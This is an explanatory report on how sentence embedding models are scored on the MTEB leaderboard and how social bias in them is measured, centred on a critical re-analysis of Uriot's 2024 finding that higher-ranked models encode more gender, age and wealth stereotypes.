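# Do Better Sentence Embedding Models Encode More Social Bias?

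## What sentence embeddings are and how their quality and bias are scored

A sentence embedding model is a neural network that maps a sentence or passage to a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. Search engines, recommenders and text classifiers work by comparing these vectors. Hundreds of such models exist, and many developers choose among them by rank on a public leaderboard. The models learn from human writing and pick up its social stereotypes. For example, the vector for "nurse" may be closer to the vectors for "she" and "woman" than to those for "he" and "man". *On Debiasing Text Embeddings Through Context Injection* (Uriot, 2024) compared 19 models and found more bias of this kind in the higher-ranked ones. How to interpret that finding depends on what the leaderboard measures and how bias is scored.

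### Vectors, cosine similarity and contrastive training

Early models such as GloVe (2014) stored one vector per word. To embed a sentence, a program averaged the vectors of its words, so "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" had identical embeddings. Newer models build on the transformer, the architecture behind large language models (LLMs), in which the vector for each word depends on the words around it. *EmbeddingGemma 2* (Vera, Dua and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical example, a small Google model of the same name. The model splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words), computes a vector for each token in context, averages the vectors, and scales the result to length 1. The output is 768 numbers, regardless of the text's length.

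The usual score of how alike two embeddings are is their cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(x, y) = \frac{x \cdot y}{\|x\|\,\|y\|}$$

The numerator multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the products, and the denominator is the product of the vectors' lengths. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), the sum is 24 and both lengths are 5, so the cosine is 24/(5 × 5) = 0.96. For (3, 4) and (−4, 3), the sum is 0, so the cosine is 0 and the vectors are at a right angle. The scale runs from −1 to 1, but few models use all of it. In many models, the embeddings lie within a narrow cone, which raises every cosine and makes raw values hard to compare between models.

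A transformer fresh from language-model training gives poor sentence vectors. Contrastive training is the standard remedy. Developers collect pairs of texts that belong together, such as a question and a passage that answers it, and adjust the network so that the two vectors of each pair move closer while vectors of unrelated texts move apart. In simplified form, the loss for a query $q$ with its matching text $p^+$ and a set of non-matching texts $n$ is

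$$L = -\log \frac{e^{\cos(q,\,p^+)/\tau}}{e^{\cos(q,\,p^+)/\tau} + \sum_{n} e^{\cos(q,\,n)/\tau}}$$

The fraction is close to 1, and the loss close to 0, when the match has a much higher cosine than everything else. The constant $\tau$, called the temperature, determines how large the gap must be. For example, with $\tau$ = 0.05, a match at cosine 0.80 and a single non-match at 0.60 give a fraction of 0.98 and a loss of 0.02, so training has little left to correct. If the non-match is also at 0.80, the fraction drops to one half, the loss rises to 0.69, and the next update pushes the query and the non-match apart. Most non-matches don't have to be collected separately, because the texts paired with the other queries in a training batch can be used. Developers also add "hard negatives", texts that look relevant but aren't, to train the model to make finer distinctions.

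### What MTEB measures

The leaderboard belongs to the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB). Muennighoff, Tazi and colleagues introduced it in *MTEB* (2022) because researchers were testing new models on a few similarity datasets, which gave little indication of how well the models handled search or clustering. The original benchmark has 58 datasets covering eight task types. Most comparisons up to 2024 use its English part, which has 56 datasets covering seven task types.

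| Task type | Datasets | Use of the vectors | Main metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 15 | Find the relevant documents in a large collection | nDCG@10 (quality of the top ten results) |
| Classification | 12 | Feed a simple classifier | Accuracy |
| Clustering | 11 | Sort texts into groups that match known labels | V-measure |
| Semantic textual similarity | 10 | Reproduce human ratings of how alike two sentences are | Spearman correlation |
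| Reranking | 4 | Order a short list by relevance to a query | Mean average precision |
| Pair classification | 3 | Tell duplicates or paraphrases from other pairs | Average precision |
| Summarization | 1 | Reproduce human ratings of machine-written summaries | Spearman correlation |

A model's overall score is the unweighted mean of its scores on the 56 datasets, so retrieval, which has fifteen times as many datasets as summarization, counts fifteen times as much. In the first results, BERT, a 2018 Google language model without contrastive training, averaged 38.3, below GloVe's 42.0. A version of BERT with supervised contrastive training averaged 48.7, and the best model at the time, ST5-XXL, averaged 59.5. No model was best on every task, and models with similar averages could have quite different strengths. For example, SGPT-5.8B-msmarco scored less than a point below ST5-XXL overall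 but eight points above it on retrieval.

The old leaderboard ranked models by this average. In the middle of the table, large gaps in rank reflect small differences in score. In Uriot's snapshot from September 2024, the 21st-place model scored 65.4 and the 46th-place model scored 63.3.

*MMTEB* (Enevoldsen, Chung and colleagues, 2025) rebuilt the benchmark. The second English version has 41 tasks and omits MS MARCO and Natural Questions, which developers often use for training. Several small English models ranked lower as a result, probably because they had trained on those datasets. The ranking otherwise changed little (a rank correlation of 0.90 with the first version). *MMTEB* also adds a multilingual benchmark with about 130 tasks in more than 250 languages.

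MTEB's ranks now also come from a Borda count, a voting method that ranks the models on each task, gives them points for their positions, and adds up the points. A model can therefore outrank another that has a higher average score. In the first multilingual results, multilingual-mpnet-base placed sixth with a mean of 52.0, ahead of multilingual-e5-small with 55.5. The correlation between bias and MTEB results may differ somewhat depending on whether it is calculated with rank or score, and on which version of MTEB is used.

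A difference of one rank means very little under any version. *MTEB-BR* (2026), a Brazilian Portuguese benchmark with 93 models, tested how far its ranking depends on the choice of tasks. When the tasks were resampled, 78.7% of all pairs of models remained clearly separated, but only about 3% of pairs adjacent in the ranking did. High scores also need careful interpretation. In *HUME*, El Assadi, Chung and colleagues (2026) had people complete samples from 16 MTEB datasets. The people averaged 77.6, and the best of 13 models averaged 80.1. But on some datasets the annotators disagreed with each other so much that a model's score above the human level may come from imitating the labellers' habits.

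The top models in 2026 are mostly adapted LLMs. In April Microsoft released Harrier, whose largest version has 27 billion parameters and averages 74.3 over 131 tasks of the multilingual benchmark, two points above the previous best. It ranked first by Borda count on the leaderboard at the time, ahead of KaLM-Embedding-Gemma3-12B and llama-embed-nemotron-8b, as reproduced in The Decoder's *Microsoft's Bing team open-sources "Harrier" embedding model*. Google's Gemini Embedding 2 scores 69.9, according to *Gemini Embedding 2* (2026). *Nemotron 3.5 Embed and Rerank* (Oldridge, 2026) reports state-of-the-art results for NVIDIA's newest family on RTEB, a leaderboard for retrieval alone, as of 30 November. General-purpose LLMs can do the same tasks directly but have not displaced embedding models, mainly because they cost more. *The Embedder's Dilemma* (Lee, 2026) found the best LLM and the best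 embedding model within half a point of each other on 37 tasks, with the LLM costing up to 1,431 times as much as an embedding model of comparable quality.

None of these scores measures social bias. Uriot notes this for the original seven task types, and it is also true of the ten that Vera and colleagues list for the current suite. One classification dataset contains toxic and harmless comments, but models are scored only on how accurately they tell them apart. A model could always place "nurse" near "she" and "engineer" near "he" without losing points, unless some dataset's labels happened to depend on the difference. To find out whether better models are more biased, researchers have to measure bias separately and compare it with the quality scores.

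### Projection onto a concept direction

One family of bias measures works by finding a line in the vector space that represents a concept such as gender, then checking where other words fall along it. Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues introduced the idea for word embeddings in 2016, and Uriot has a version for sentence embedding models.

The researcher starts from pairs of terms that differ mainly in the concept: she and he, mother and father, aunt and uncle, twenty pairs in all for gender. With the embeddings of the female terms as the rows of a matrix $X_1$ and those of the male terms as the rows of $X_2$, the difference $\Delta X = X_2 - X_1$ has one row per pair. Each row mixes gender with whatever else separates the two words (an aunt is not just a female uncle, as far as word use goes). A singular value decomposition, a standard way to break a matrix into its main directions, extracts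 the few directions $b_1, \dots, b_k$ that account for most of the differences. The 2016 method simply takes the first. Uriot instead keeps the one that best separates the original terms:

$$g = \arg\max_{b} \mathrm{AUC}(b)$$

AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen male term lands further along the line than a randomly chosen female one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. In Uriot's experience, a line with an AUC below 0.8 does not capture the concept well, and a bias score computed from it is unreliable.

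The bias score itself comes from a second list, for gender a list of occupations. Their embeddings form a matrix $A$, and the product $Ag$ gives the position of each occupation on the line. Ten volunteers had rated every occupation between 0 (female) and 1 (male), and the score is the correlation between their mean ratings $y$ and the positions:

$$\rho = \mathrm{corr}(y, Ag)$$

To rule out luck, Uriot compares $\rho$ with the correlations that random numbers produce in place of $Ag$.

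The method makes the concept explicit, which helps anyone who later wants to remove it. But it requires matched pairs, which are easy to find for gender and hard to find for wealth, where Uriot's list includes "lean" and "fat". The ratings are the opinions of ten people. A concept may also need more than one dimension, since two often did much better than one.

### The association test

The other family skips the line and works on cosine similarities directly. It goes back to the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which Aylin Caliskan and colleagues published in 2017 on the model of a psychological test of implicit attitudes. The test needs two sets of target texts, $X$ and $Y$, and two sets of attribute texts, $A$ and $B$. Let $X$ hold occupations that people associate with women, $Y$ occupations that people associate with men, $A$ female terms and $B$ male terms. May, Wang and colleagues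 (2019), in *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders*, give the formulas. For a single occupation $w$, the association is the difference between two average similarities:

$$s(w, A, B) = \mathrm{mean}_{a \in A} \cos(w, a) - \mathrm{mean}_{b \in B} \cos(w, b)$$

A positive value means that the occupation lies closer to the female terms. The effect size compares the two groups of occupations:

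$$d = \frac{\mathrm{mean}_{x \in X}\, s(x, A, B) - \mathrm{mean}_{y \in Y}\, s(y, A, B)}{\mathrm{std\_dev}_{w \in X \cup Y}\, s(w, A, B)}$$

A permutation test checks whether the difference is statistically significant. It repeatedly splits the occupations at random into two groups of equal size and counts how often a random split gives a bigger difference than the original split.

WEAT uses single words, but sentence embedding models are built for sentences, so May and colleagues created the Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT), which inserts each word into several templates with as little meaning of their own as possible. For example, "Katie" becomes "This is Katie." and "love" becomes "There is love." SEAT uses the same formulas as WEAT, with sentence vectors in place of word vectors. Because the templates add almost no meaning, any association should come from the inserted word, although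 May and colleagues came to doubt that the templates are as neutral as they look. They also warn that the test can show that bias is present but not that it is absent.

For example, suppose a model gives four occupations these association differences (female minus male similarity): nurse 0.08, nanny 0.06, miner −0.05, pilot −0.03. The first two average 0.07 and the last two −0.04, so the group means differ by 0.11. The sample standard deviation of all four numbers is about 0.065, so $d$ is 0.11 / 0.065, or about 1.7.

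That is close to the maximum $d$ for four values in two equal groups, which is 1.73. It could still be due to chance, because four occupations can be split into two labelled pairs in only six ways, so the real split would score highest by chance one time in six. A serious test needs longer lists. The result also depends on which standard deviation is used. The population version, which divides by four instead of three, gives 1.97 for the same numbers.

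Uriot uses a simpler variant, the share of occupations that lean to the expected side. Without bias, the score would be about 0.5. In the example, all four occupations lean that way, so the score is 1.0.

### Larger associations or closer agreement

One model can "capture more bias" than another in two senses. Its associations can be larger, so that the cosine gap between "nurse" and "miner" is wider. Its associations can also agree more closely with human stereotypes, so that the jobs people think of as most female lie nearest the female terms, in roughly the same order. A model can be more biased in one sense but not the other. Suppose people rate how female each job seems, from 0 to 1, and give nurse and nanny 0.9, pilot 0.3 and miner 0.1. Here are three imaginary models, and the first is the one from the example.

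| Model | Nurse | Nanny | Miner | Pilot | Gap between group means | Effect size d | Correlation with ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.08 | 0.06 | −0.05 | −0.03 | 0.11 | 1.70 | 0.99 |
| Second | 0.008 | 0.006 | −0.005 | −0.003 | 0.011 | 1.70 | 0.99 |
| Third | 0.30 | 0.02 | −0.02 | −0.20 | 0.27 | 1.31 | 0.67 |

The second model's associations are a tenth the size of the first's, but its $d$ and correlation are identical because both measures divide out the scale. The third model has by far the widest gap but scores lowest on both measures because nearly all of its bias is in two of the four jobs. Uriot's count is 1.0, the maximum, for all three models.

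A high correlation $\rho$ in the projection method is evidence of agreement with human raters, but it doesn't measure the size of the bias. The effect size $d$, despite its name, mostly reflects how cleanly the two groups separate relative to the spread within the model. Only the raw gap is a size in the everyday sense, and it is also the number most distorted when a model gives high or low cosines across the board. Agreement with human raters is similar to what MTEB's ten similarity datasets measure, since they also score a model by the correlation between its cosines and people's judgments.

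## The 19-model study that found more bias in higher-ranked models

Uriot, who works at NATO's communications and information agency in The Hague, tested two hypotheses in a comparison published in October 2024. He expected models ranked higher on MTEB to capture concepts such as gender, age and wealth more clearly, along with more of the stereotypes attached to them. He also expected these models to respond better to an added sentence meant to cancel the stereotype, such as a statement that the person's gender is unknown.

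### Models, word lists and sentences

Uriot tested 14 embedding models and 5 general language models (Mistral, Phi-3, Qwen2, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1). The general language models have no special training for embedding, so he used each model's vector for the last token of a text. These five have no MTEB score, and neither does XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual language model that he counts among the 14, so only 13 models can be compared with the leaderboard. On 20 September 2024, the best of them, stella-en-1.5B-v5, ranked third. Eight more ranked between 21st and 54th, and four older but still popular models ranked between 116th and 134th.

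The study pairs gender with 48 occupations, age with about thirty character traits, and wealth with 34 ethnic groups. For the association test, Uriot split each list in two according to the stereotype. Eighteen occupations, including nurse, librarian and nanny, count as female, and the other thirty, including surgeon, miner and pilot, count as male. "Forgetful" and "stubborn" are matched with old age, and "energetic" and "open-minded" with youth. The split of ethnic groups is harder to defend, because the poorer half includes Zulu, Navajo and Maori, while the richer half includes Tibetan, Kurdish and Latino alongside Scandinavian and Caucasian. If a model's associations don't match this split, the model may have little bias about wealth, or the split may describe the stereotype poorly.

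For the projection method, the ten volunteers rated the traits and ethnic groups on the same scale as the occupations, with 0 for the group that suffers discrimination (the old, the poor). They knew what Uriot would use the labels for, so they were probably thinking about discrimination when they wrote them.

The models receive each item inside a short text. For an occupation, the text says that someone wants information about a person and continues, "This person's profession is nurse." Three longer versions add a sentence saying that the person's gender is unknown, that the person is a woman, or that the person is a man. For age, the added sentence gives the person's age as "unknown", "old" or "young", and for wealth it gives their social status as unknown, "poor" or "wealthy". Only the version without an added sentence measures the model's own bias. The others test whether context can change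 that bias.

### From vectors to two bias scores

Uriot's projection score depends on the choice of line. In multilingual-e5-large-instruct, the line that best separates female from male terms has a near-perfect AUC of 0.96, but it isn't the leading direction. The best gender line in XLM-RoBERTa reaches only 0.72, and the best age line in Mistral only 0.63, both below his threshold of 0.8. He checks each line on the same terms that produced it, so even the good values may be somewhat too high.

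In one model, which, judging by the numbers, must be GIST-large-Embedding-v0, the positions of the 48 occupations on the gender line have a correlation of 0.71 with the volunteers' ratings. Almost none of 10,000 random projections do as well. A correlation of 0.34 in the same model is unremarkable, because 19% of the random projections match it. The published scores are absolute values, so a model whose gender line is unrelated to the stereotype will still score somewhat above zero, and small differences among the low scores mean little.

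The second score is the binomial version of the association test. With $s(a)$ as the association of occupation $a$ (female minus male similarity), $A_1$ as the set of stereotypically female occupations, $A_2$ as the set of male ones, and $n$ as the number of occupations in both, the share on the expected side is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{\#\{a \in A_1 : s(a) > 0\} + \#\{a \in A_2 : s(a) < 0\}}{n}$$

If 45 of the 48 occupations fall on the expected side, the score is 0.94. The binomial test then treats each occupation as a fair coin toss and computes the probability of getting at least 45 heads in 48 tosses. Even getting at least 31 heads, a score of 0.65 or higher, would happen less than 5% of the time.

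### More bias at the top of the ranking

Averaged over the three concepts, MTEB rank correlates at 0.76 with AUC, so higher-ranked models tend to represent the concepts more clearly. It correlates at 0.79 with bias on the projection score and 0.77 with bias on the count. The two bias scores correlate at 0.82 with each other, which Uriot considers notable because they are calculated so differently. But both use the same word lists, templates and models, so a flaw in any of these would affect both scores.

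The paper's results tables don't name the models, so the names below follow the order in its summary chart, which differs in one place from the order in its list of MTEB scores. This matching is probably right, because it gives high scores to the nine models that Uriot names in the text as highly biased and reproduces the published rank correlation of 0.79 between MTEB rank and mean projection score. The order in the MTEB list would give 0.75.

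| Model | MTEB score (rank) | Gender correlation | Age correlation | Wealth correlation | Mean correlation | Mean count score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| stella-en-1.5B-v5 | 71.2 (3) | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.89 |
| gte-large-en-v1.5 | 65.4 (21) | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| mxbai-embed-large-v1 | 64.7 (25) | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.78 |
| UAE-Large-V1 | 64.6 (26) | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.82 |
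| multilingual-e5-large-instruct | 64.4 (30) | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| GIST-large-Embedding-v0 | 64.3 (32) | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.18 | 0.47 | 0.74 |
| bge-large-en-v1.5 | 64.2 (33) | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.81 |
| ember-v1 | 63.3 (46) | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| nomic-embed-text-v1 | 62.4 (54) | 0.17 | 0.63 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.64 |
| sentence-t5-xl | 57.9 (116) | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
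| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 57.8 (117) | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.66 |
| all-MiniLM-L12-v2 | 56.5 (127) | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.57 |
| all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | 56.1 (134) | 0.42 | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.52 |

The results are clearest for gender, where 45 to 47 of the 48 occupations lie on the stereotyped side in each of the eight highest-ranked models. They are weakest for wealth, as one might expect from its word lists. None of the 13 models correlates above 0.56 with the volunteers' ratings of ethnic groups, and the count for two of the top eight is not statistically significant.

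The age counts appear to contain a copying error. In rows 3 to 12 of the published table, the "age unknown" figure equals the figure without added context from the row above, exactly in nine rows and to within 0.01 in the other. One of the two columns has probably shifted by a row, but the paper doesn't show which. The counts in the table give a rank correlation with MTEB of 0.84 instead of the published 0.77, or 0.64 without the age column. The correlation for this score is therefore less certain than the one for projections, though it is positive with or without the age column.

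Uriot's likely explanation is that the better the model, "the more intricate relationships and concepts it is able ...", such as the interaction between gender and occupations. The AUC results partly support this, since AUC rises with both rank and bias. He applies the same reasoning to the five language models, whose AUC and average bias are low. He thinks they miss subtle relationships in the data, so their low scores don't prove that their embeddings are good and unbiased. This is an early form of the view that a model can't learn meaning well without also learning stereotypes.

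The explanation fits the numbers, but the study doesn't test it against alternatives. A low AUC also makes the bias score unreliable, so part of the correlation may come from comparing models whose bias the method can measure with models whose bias it can't. Llama 3.1 shows how large the uncertainty is. If the row order is right, its gender correlation is 0.81, the second highest of the 19 models, yet its count is only 0.38, a value that arises when every occupation lies nearer the female terms. Both results are possible because the occupations can be in the stereotyped order along a line even if they are all on the same side of the midpoint.

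### Adding context to cancel the bias

Earlier debiasing methods changed the vectors or retrained the model. Uriot wanted to know whether adding a sentence of context could reduce bias instead, since developers advertise modern models as capturing the meaning of whole passages. If they did, "nurse" followed by a statement that the person could be of either sex should be about equally far from the female and male terms.

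When the added sentence states the person's gender, the stronger models' embeddings reflect it. If the sentence says the person is a man, the top eight models and sentence-t5-xl place all 48 occupations, including nurse and nanny, closer to the male terms. The two MiniLM models still place 19% of the occupations closer to the female terms, all-mpnet-base-v2 places 33% there, and XLM-RoBERTa, Mistral, Llama 3.1 and Phi-3 place all of them there. Nearly every model also gets a perfect score when the sentence says the person is a woman, but this isn't evidence of understanding for models that place every occupation closer to the female terms regardless of the stated gender.

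A statement that the gender is unknown works much less well. For this version, Uriot reports either the share of occupations on the stereotyped side or the share on the female side, whichever is larger. In the top eight models, this number is between 0.69 and 0.94, compared with a stereotyped share of at least 0.94 without the statement. In multilingual-e5-large-instruct, it stays at 0.94. A drop like the one to 0.73 in mxbai-embed-large-v1 is hard to interpret, because it could mean that 35 occupations are still on the stereotyped side or that 35 are now on the female side.

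In the second outcome, which he calls the "over-compensating effect", a sentence meant to make the vector neutral pushes it towards the group that suffers discrimination. In all-MiniLM-L12-v2, 65% of the occupations lie on the stereotyped side without context. With "gender unknown" the figure is 1.0, almost certainly because all 48 now lie nearer the female terms. Among the highest-ranked models, the effect is clearest for wealth. When the context says that social status is unknown, five of the top eight models, including stella-en-1.5B-v5, score 1.0, most likely because every ethnic group moved to the poverty side.

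Some of the apparent over-compensation comes from how the scores are counted. XLM-RoBERTa, Mistral, Llama 3.1 and Phi-3 go from 0.38 to 1.0 on gender, but the added sentence made no difference that the test can detect. Both scores mean that all the occupations are on the female side, and the 1.0 simply reports the other share.

On the projection score, "Gender unknown" lowers the correlation with the volunteers' ratings from 0.61 to 0.02 in UAE-Large-V1 and from 0.66 to 0.12 in mxbai-embed-large-v1. Uriot credits only these two models and Gemma 2 with taking the statement into account. But stating that the person is a woman lowers the same correlations almost as far, to 0.09 and 0.18, so the extra sentence may be obscuring the occupation, whatever it says about gender. In gte-large-en-v1.5 the correlation only falls from 0.83 to 0.73, and for age in stella-en-1.5B-v5 it rises slightly.

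The second hypothesis therefore holds for statements that give information, but not for those that withhold it. Uriot links this failure to earlier evidence that embedding models have trouble distinguishing similar meaning from similar wording. Adding "gender unknown" to search queries to reduce bias could make the results less balanced.

### A small search test

An exercise with UAE-Large-V1 shows how this could affect search results. Uriot wrote five statements about military careers, each in a female, a male and a neutral version, and added five unrelated sentences about topics such as cats and trains. The query was for information about high-ranking army personnel. The male version ranked above the female version for all five statements. When the query included "gender not known", the female versions were the closest to it overall.

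He describes the possible impact on this task as severe, but the published ranking shows a milder effect. All fifteen relevant statements rank above all five unrelated ones, and the first ten results are three female, three male and four neutral statements. A cutoff at ten would exclude five relevant statements regardless of gender. The bias is visible in the order, and it would matter most to someone who reads only the first two results, a neutral statement and a male one.

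Uriot's remedy is to search twice. The program retrieves the top ten results for a female version of the query, then goes down the results for a male version until all ten have appeared. In the example, this returns exactly the fifteen relevant statements. The method works only if the developer knows in advance which bias to expect, and he presents it as a first idea for further study.

### Two clusters of models

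The sample is the weak point of the main finding. The 13 scored models form two clusters, nine at ranks 3 to 54 and four at ranks 116 to 134, with none in between. The mean projection score is 0.55 in the upper cluster and 0.29 in the lower one. Two groups with different averages can produce a high correlation even if rank and bias are unrelated within each group. Another difference between the newer and older models, such as their training data, could therefore explain the result as well as quality could.

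Whether bias also goes up with rank inside the upper cluster depends on the score and on two models. These are the rank correlations that follow from the published numbers, with positive values meaning more bias at better ranks:

| Models compared | Number | Projection score | Count score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All with an MTEB score | 13 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Upper cluster (ranks 3 to 54) | 9 | 0.77 | 0.55 |
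| Upper cluster without its first and last model (ranks 21 to 46) | 7 | 0.64 | 0.04 |

On the projection score, the relationship is nearly as strong within the upper cluster as across the whole sample, so the gap between the clusters can't be the only cause. It is still positive without stella-en-1.5B-v5 at the top and nomic-embed-text-v1 at the bottom, but with the seven models that remain, chance would produce a correlation of that size about one time in seven. On the count, the relationship disappears without those two models, but this is only weak evidence against a trend. The seven models lie within about two points of each other on MTEB, and their gender counts are so close to the maximum that they differ by at most two occupations, so a real trend in this range would hardly show up in the count.

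The seven may also not be independent cases. The projection scores of bge-large-en-v1.5 and ember-v1 are within 0.01 of each other on all three concepts, which would be unlikely if the models were unrelated. If several models share a base or training data, the effective sample is smaller than 13. Even with 13 independent models, a correlation of 0.79 is compatible with a true value between roughly 0.4 and 0.9.

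The most striking exception is sentence-t5-xl, in the lower cluster. It ranks 116th but has a mean projection score of 0.60, higher than six of the nine models in the upper cluster, and it is the only one of the 13 to place all 48 occupations on the stereotyped side. All-mpnet-base-v2 ranks one place lower, with an MTEB score only 0.1 points lower, but its mean projection score is 0.28. Nomic-embed-text-v1 is the opposite exception. It scores 4.5 points higher than sentence-t5-xl on MTEB but is much less biased on average, and its gender correlation is 0.17, compared with 0.79 for sentence-t5-xl.

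Without sentence-t5-xl, the correlation over the remaining twelve models would be 0.90, so a single model can change the correlation considerably. The finding also has exceptions, since a model can encode a strong gender stereotype and do poorly on MTEB, and a model in the top 60 can show little gender bias on the projection score. Of the nine models Uriot lists as highly biased, eight are in the upper cluster of nine and one is in the lower cluster of four. If bias were unrelated to cluster, a split at least that uneven would happen about one time in twenty.

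### Newer models

The MTEB ranks are now more than two years old, and MTEB has since changed its tasks and ranking method. The sample included none of the 2026 leaders, such as Harrier and Gemini Embedding 2. No 2025 or 2026 study appears to have repeated the comparison between MTEB rank and bias on newer models, though several have measured bias in individual ones.

*Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) applied the association test to job advertisements with Gemma's and Qwen3's embedding models. The effect sizes were between 1.01 and 1.45, so the associations persist in newer models, but two models are too few to show a trend with rank. *Bias in Text Embedding Models* (2024), which appeared a few months before Uriot's study, also gives a reason to be careful with small sets of words. Its results mostly agree across models for nurse and CEO but not for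 every occupation, and the size and even the direction of the bias can change with the words in the prompt.

Two studies of recruitment compare models, though neither tests the correlation with rank. Yadav (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Strategy, Not Just Data*, compared six multilingual models and measured more gender bias after one kind of further training, in which a model learns to imitate another model's outputs. The difference was unstable, and in some cases reversed, once she removed the direction that all the vectors share. Jouanneau, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomy-Driven Synthetic Dataset for Retrieval Effectiveness and Fairness Evaluation in Hiring*, changed only the gender markers in freelancers' profiles and checked whether the search ranking changed. In languages with grammatical gender, they found no systematic relationship between a model's size and its fairness, and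 models of similar size could differ markedly. This doesn't contradict Uriot's result, because size is only a rough proxy for MTEB rank and a reaction to grammatical endings is narrower than a stereotype about nurses. But it does make it seem unlikely that stronger models are always less fair.

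## The view that learning meaning well includes learning stereotypes

Uriot explains the correlation by saying that better models capture more intricate relationships. The idea behind this explanation predates Uriot's work. Embedding models learn meaning from patterns in how people use words, and stereotypes are among these patterns. On this view, a model that learns the patterns more accurately will also reproduce the stereotypes more accurately, even if nothing went wrong in its training.

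### Co-occurrence and the training objective

The mechanism is easiest to see in GloVe, whose objective Friedman, Schmer-Galunder and colleagues (2019) describe in *Relating Word Embedding Gender Biases to Gender Gaps*. The program counts how often each pair of words occurs close together in a large body of text. It then adjusts the vectors until the dot product of any two words (the numerator of the cosine formula) is close to the logarithm of their count. Suppose "nurse" occurs near "she" four times as often as near "he". Apart from a correction for how common "she" and "he" are overall, training pushes the vectors towards

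$$\text{nurse}\cdot\text{she} - \text{nurse}\cdot\text{he} \approx \log 4 \approx 1.39$$

The same procedure brings "rose" closer to "lovely" and "Paris" closer to "France". The loss depends only on how well the dot products fit the counts and has no term that separates a stereotype from a definition or a fact. Vectors without the link between "nurse" and "she" would therefore fit the text worse.

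Sentence embedding models learn from the same regularities in two stages. The underlying transformer first learns to predict words from their context. Then, in contrastive training, if passages about nurses often contain "she", a vector for "nurse" that is closer to "she" makes the matching passage slightly easier to identify, which lowers the loss. But contrastive training may weaken associations that don't help to match pairs, so the argument is less direct for these models than for GloVe. Most of the evidence for the argument comes from word embeddings.

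### Flowers, names and occupations

The best-known statement of the argument comes from Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*. They took a GloVe model already trained on 840 billion tokens of web text and looked for biases that psychologists had found with the Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people pair concepts. For example, people pair flowers with pleasant words faster than they pair insects with them. The researchers used the word lists from the psychological studies, apart from some rare names they had to drop, so they couldn't choose words to suit their hypothesis.

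| First and second target set | First and second attribute set | Effect size d |
|---|---|---|
| Flowers, insects | Pleasant, unpleasant | 1.50 |
| Musical instruments, weapons | Pleasant, unpleasant | 1.53 |
| European American, African American names | Pleasant, unpleasant | 1.41 |
| Young, old people's names | Pleasant, unpleasant | 1.21 |
| Male, female names | Career, family | 1.81 |
| Mathematics, arts | Male, female terms | 1.06 |
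| Science, arts | Male, female terms | 1.24 |

The maximum score is 2. The two harmless associations at the top score within the range of the social ones, so the scores give no basis for treating stereotypes as a different kind of association.

A second test compares the vectors with real-world statistics. It divides each occupation's association $s(w, A, B)$ from the association test by the standard deviation of the occupation's cosines with all the female and male terms. For 50 occupations, this score correlated at 0.90 with the percentage of the occupation's American workers who were women in 2015. For names that both sexes use, such as Kelly and Jamie, it correlated at 0.84 with the share of women among people with the name in the 1990 census. GloVe could have learned these patterns only from its training text. A link between "nurse" and "she" is thus both a stereotype and fairly accurate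 information about the labour market.

Caliskan and colleagues conclude that a system that learns enough about language to understand and produce it will also acquire historic cultural associations, "some of which can be objectionable". Their 2016 draft, *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016), made stronger claims, including that "bias is meaning" and that "eliminating bias is eliminating information". They dropped the word "necessarily" from the published title.

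In earlier pilot studies of word association, raw co-occurrence counts gave much weaker results than GloVe. GloVe compresses the counts for millions of words into 300 numbers per word, so words with similar neighbours end up with similar vectors even if they rarely occur together. The better method of representing meaning also gave the clearer associations, but a comparison of two methods doesn't establish a trend across models.

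### A century of text, and what it records

If embeddings record regularities in text, their biases should change when society and its writing change. *Word embeddings quantify 100 years of gender and ethnic stereotypes* (Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues, 2018) tested this with nine embeddings of historical American texts, one for each decade from the 1910s to the 1990s. Its bias score is the difference between an occupation's average distance from female terms and its average distance from male terms. In every decade, the score's correlation with women's share of the occupation was at least 0.35. A single regression line for all nine decades explained 24% of the variation, and adjusting separately for each decade raised this to 30%, so a given score meant roughly the same share of women in any decade. From the 1950s to the 1990s, the average bias moved towards zero as more women entered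 these occupations.

The pattern also holds across places. In data from 656,636 participants, Lewis and Lupyan (2020) found that gender associations in the statistics of 25 languages strongly predicted their speakers' implicit associations. Friedman and colleagues built separate embeddings from English tweets for 99 countries. The gender bias of words about government explained 28% of the variation in women's political empowerment, while random word lists explained at most 9% of the variation in any gender gap. Other gaps, such as the one in wage equality, had almost no relationship with any word list.

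Text is still not a neutral record of society. In the historical embeddings, occupations with equal numbers of men and women were closer to the male terms. Garg and colleagues also examined an embedding of Google News articles, in which the bias score correlated at 0.67 with women's actual share of an occupation but at 0.81 with ordinary people's ratings of how female the occupation seemed. After they removed the part of both the ratings and the bias scores that census figures could predict, the remainders also correlated at 0.81. The jobs that the embedding represented as more female than their workforce were therefore largely the jobs that people also thought were more female than they are. In the study's 2017 preprint, they put women's actual share and the stereotype ratings into one regression, and only the ratings remained significant.

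This result supports the argument by providing good evidence that embeddings learn stereotypes themselves, and not only the facts behind them. But it rules out the defence that a biased embedding simply describes the world as it is. A better embedding more accurately summarizes what people write, including their exaggerations.

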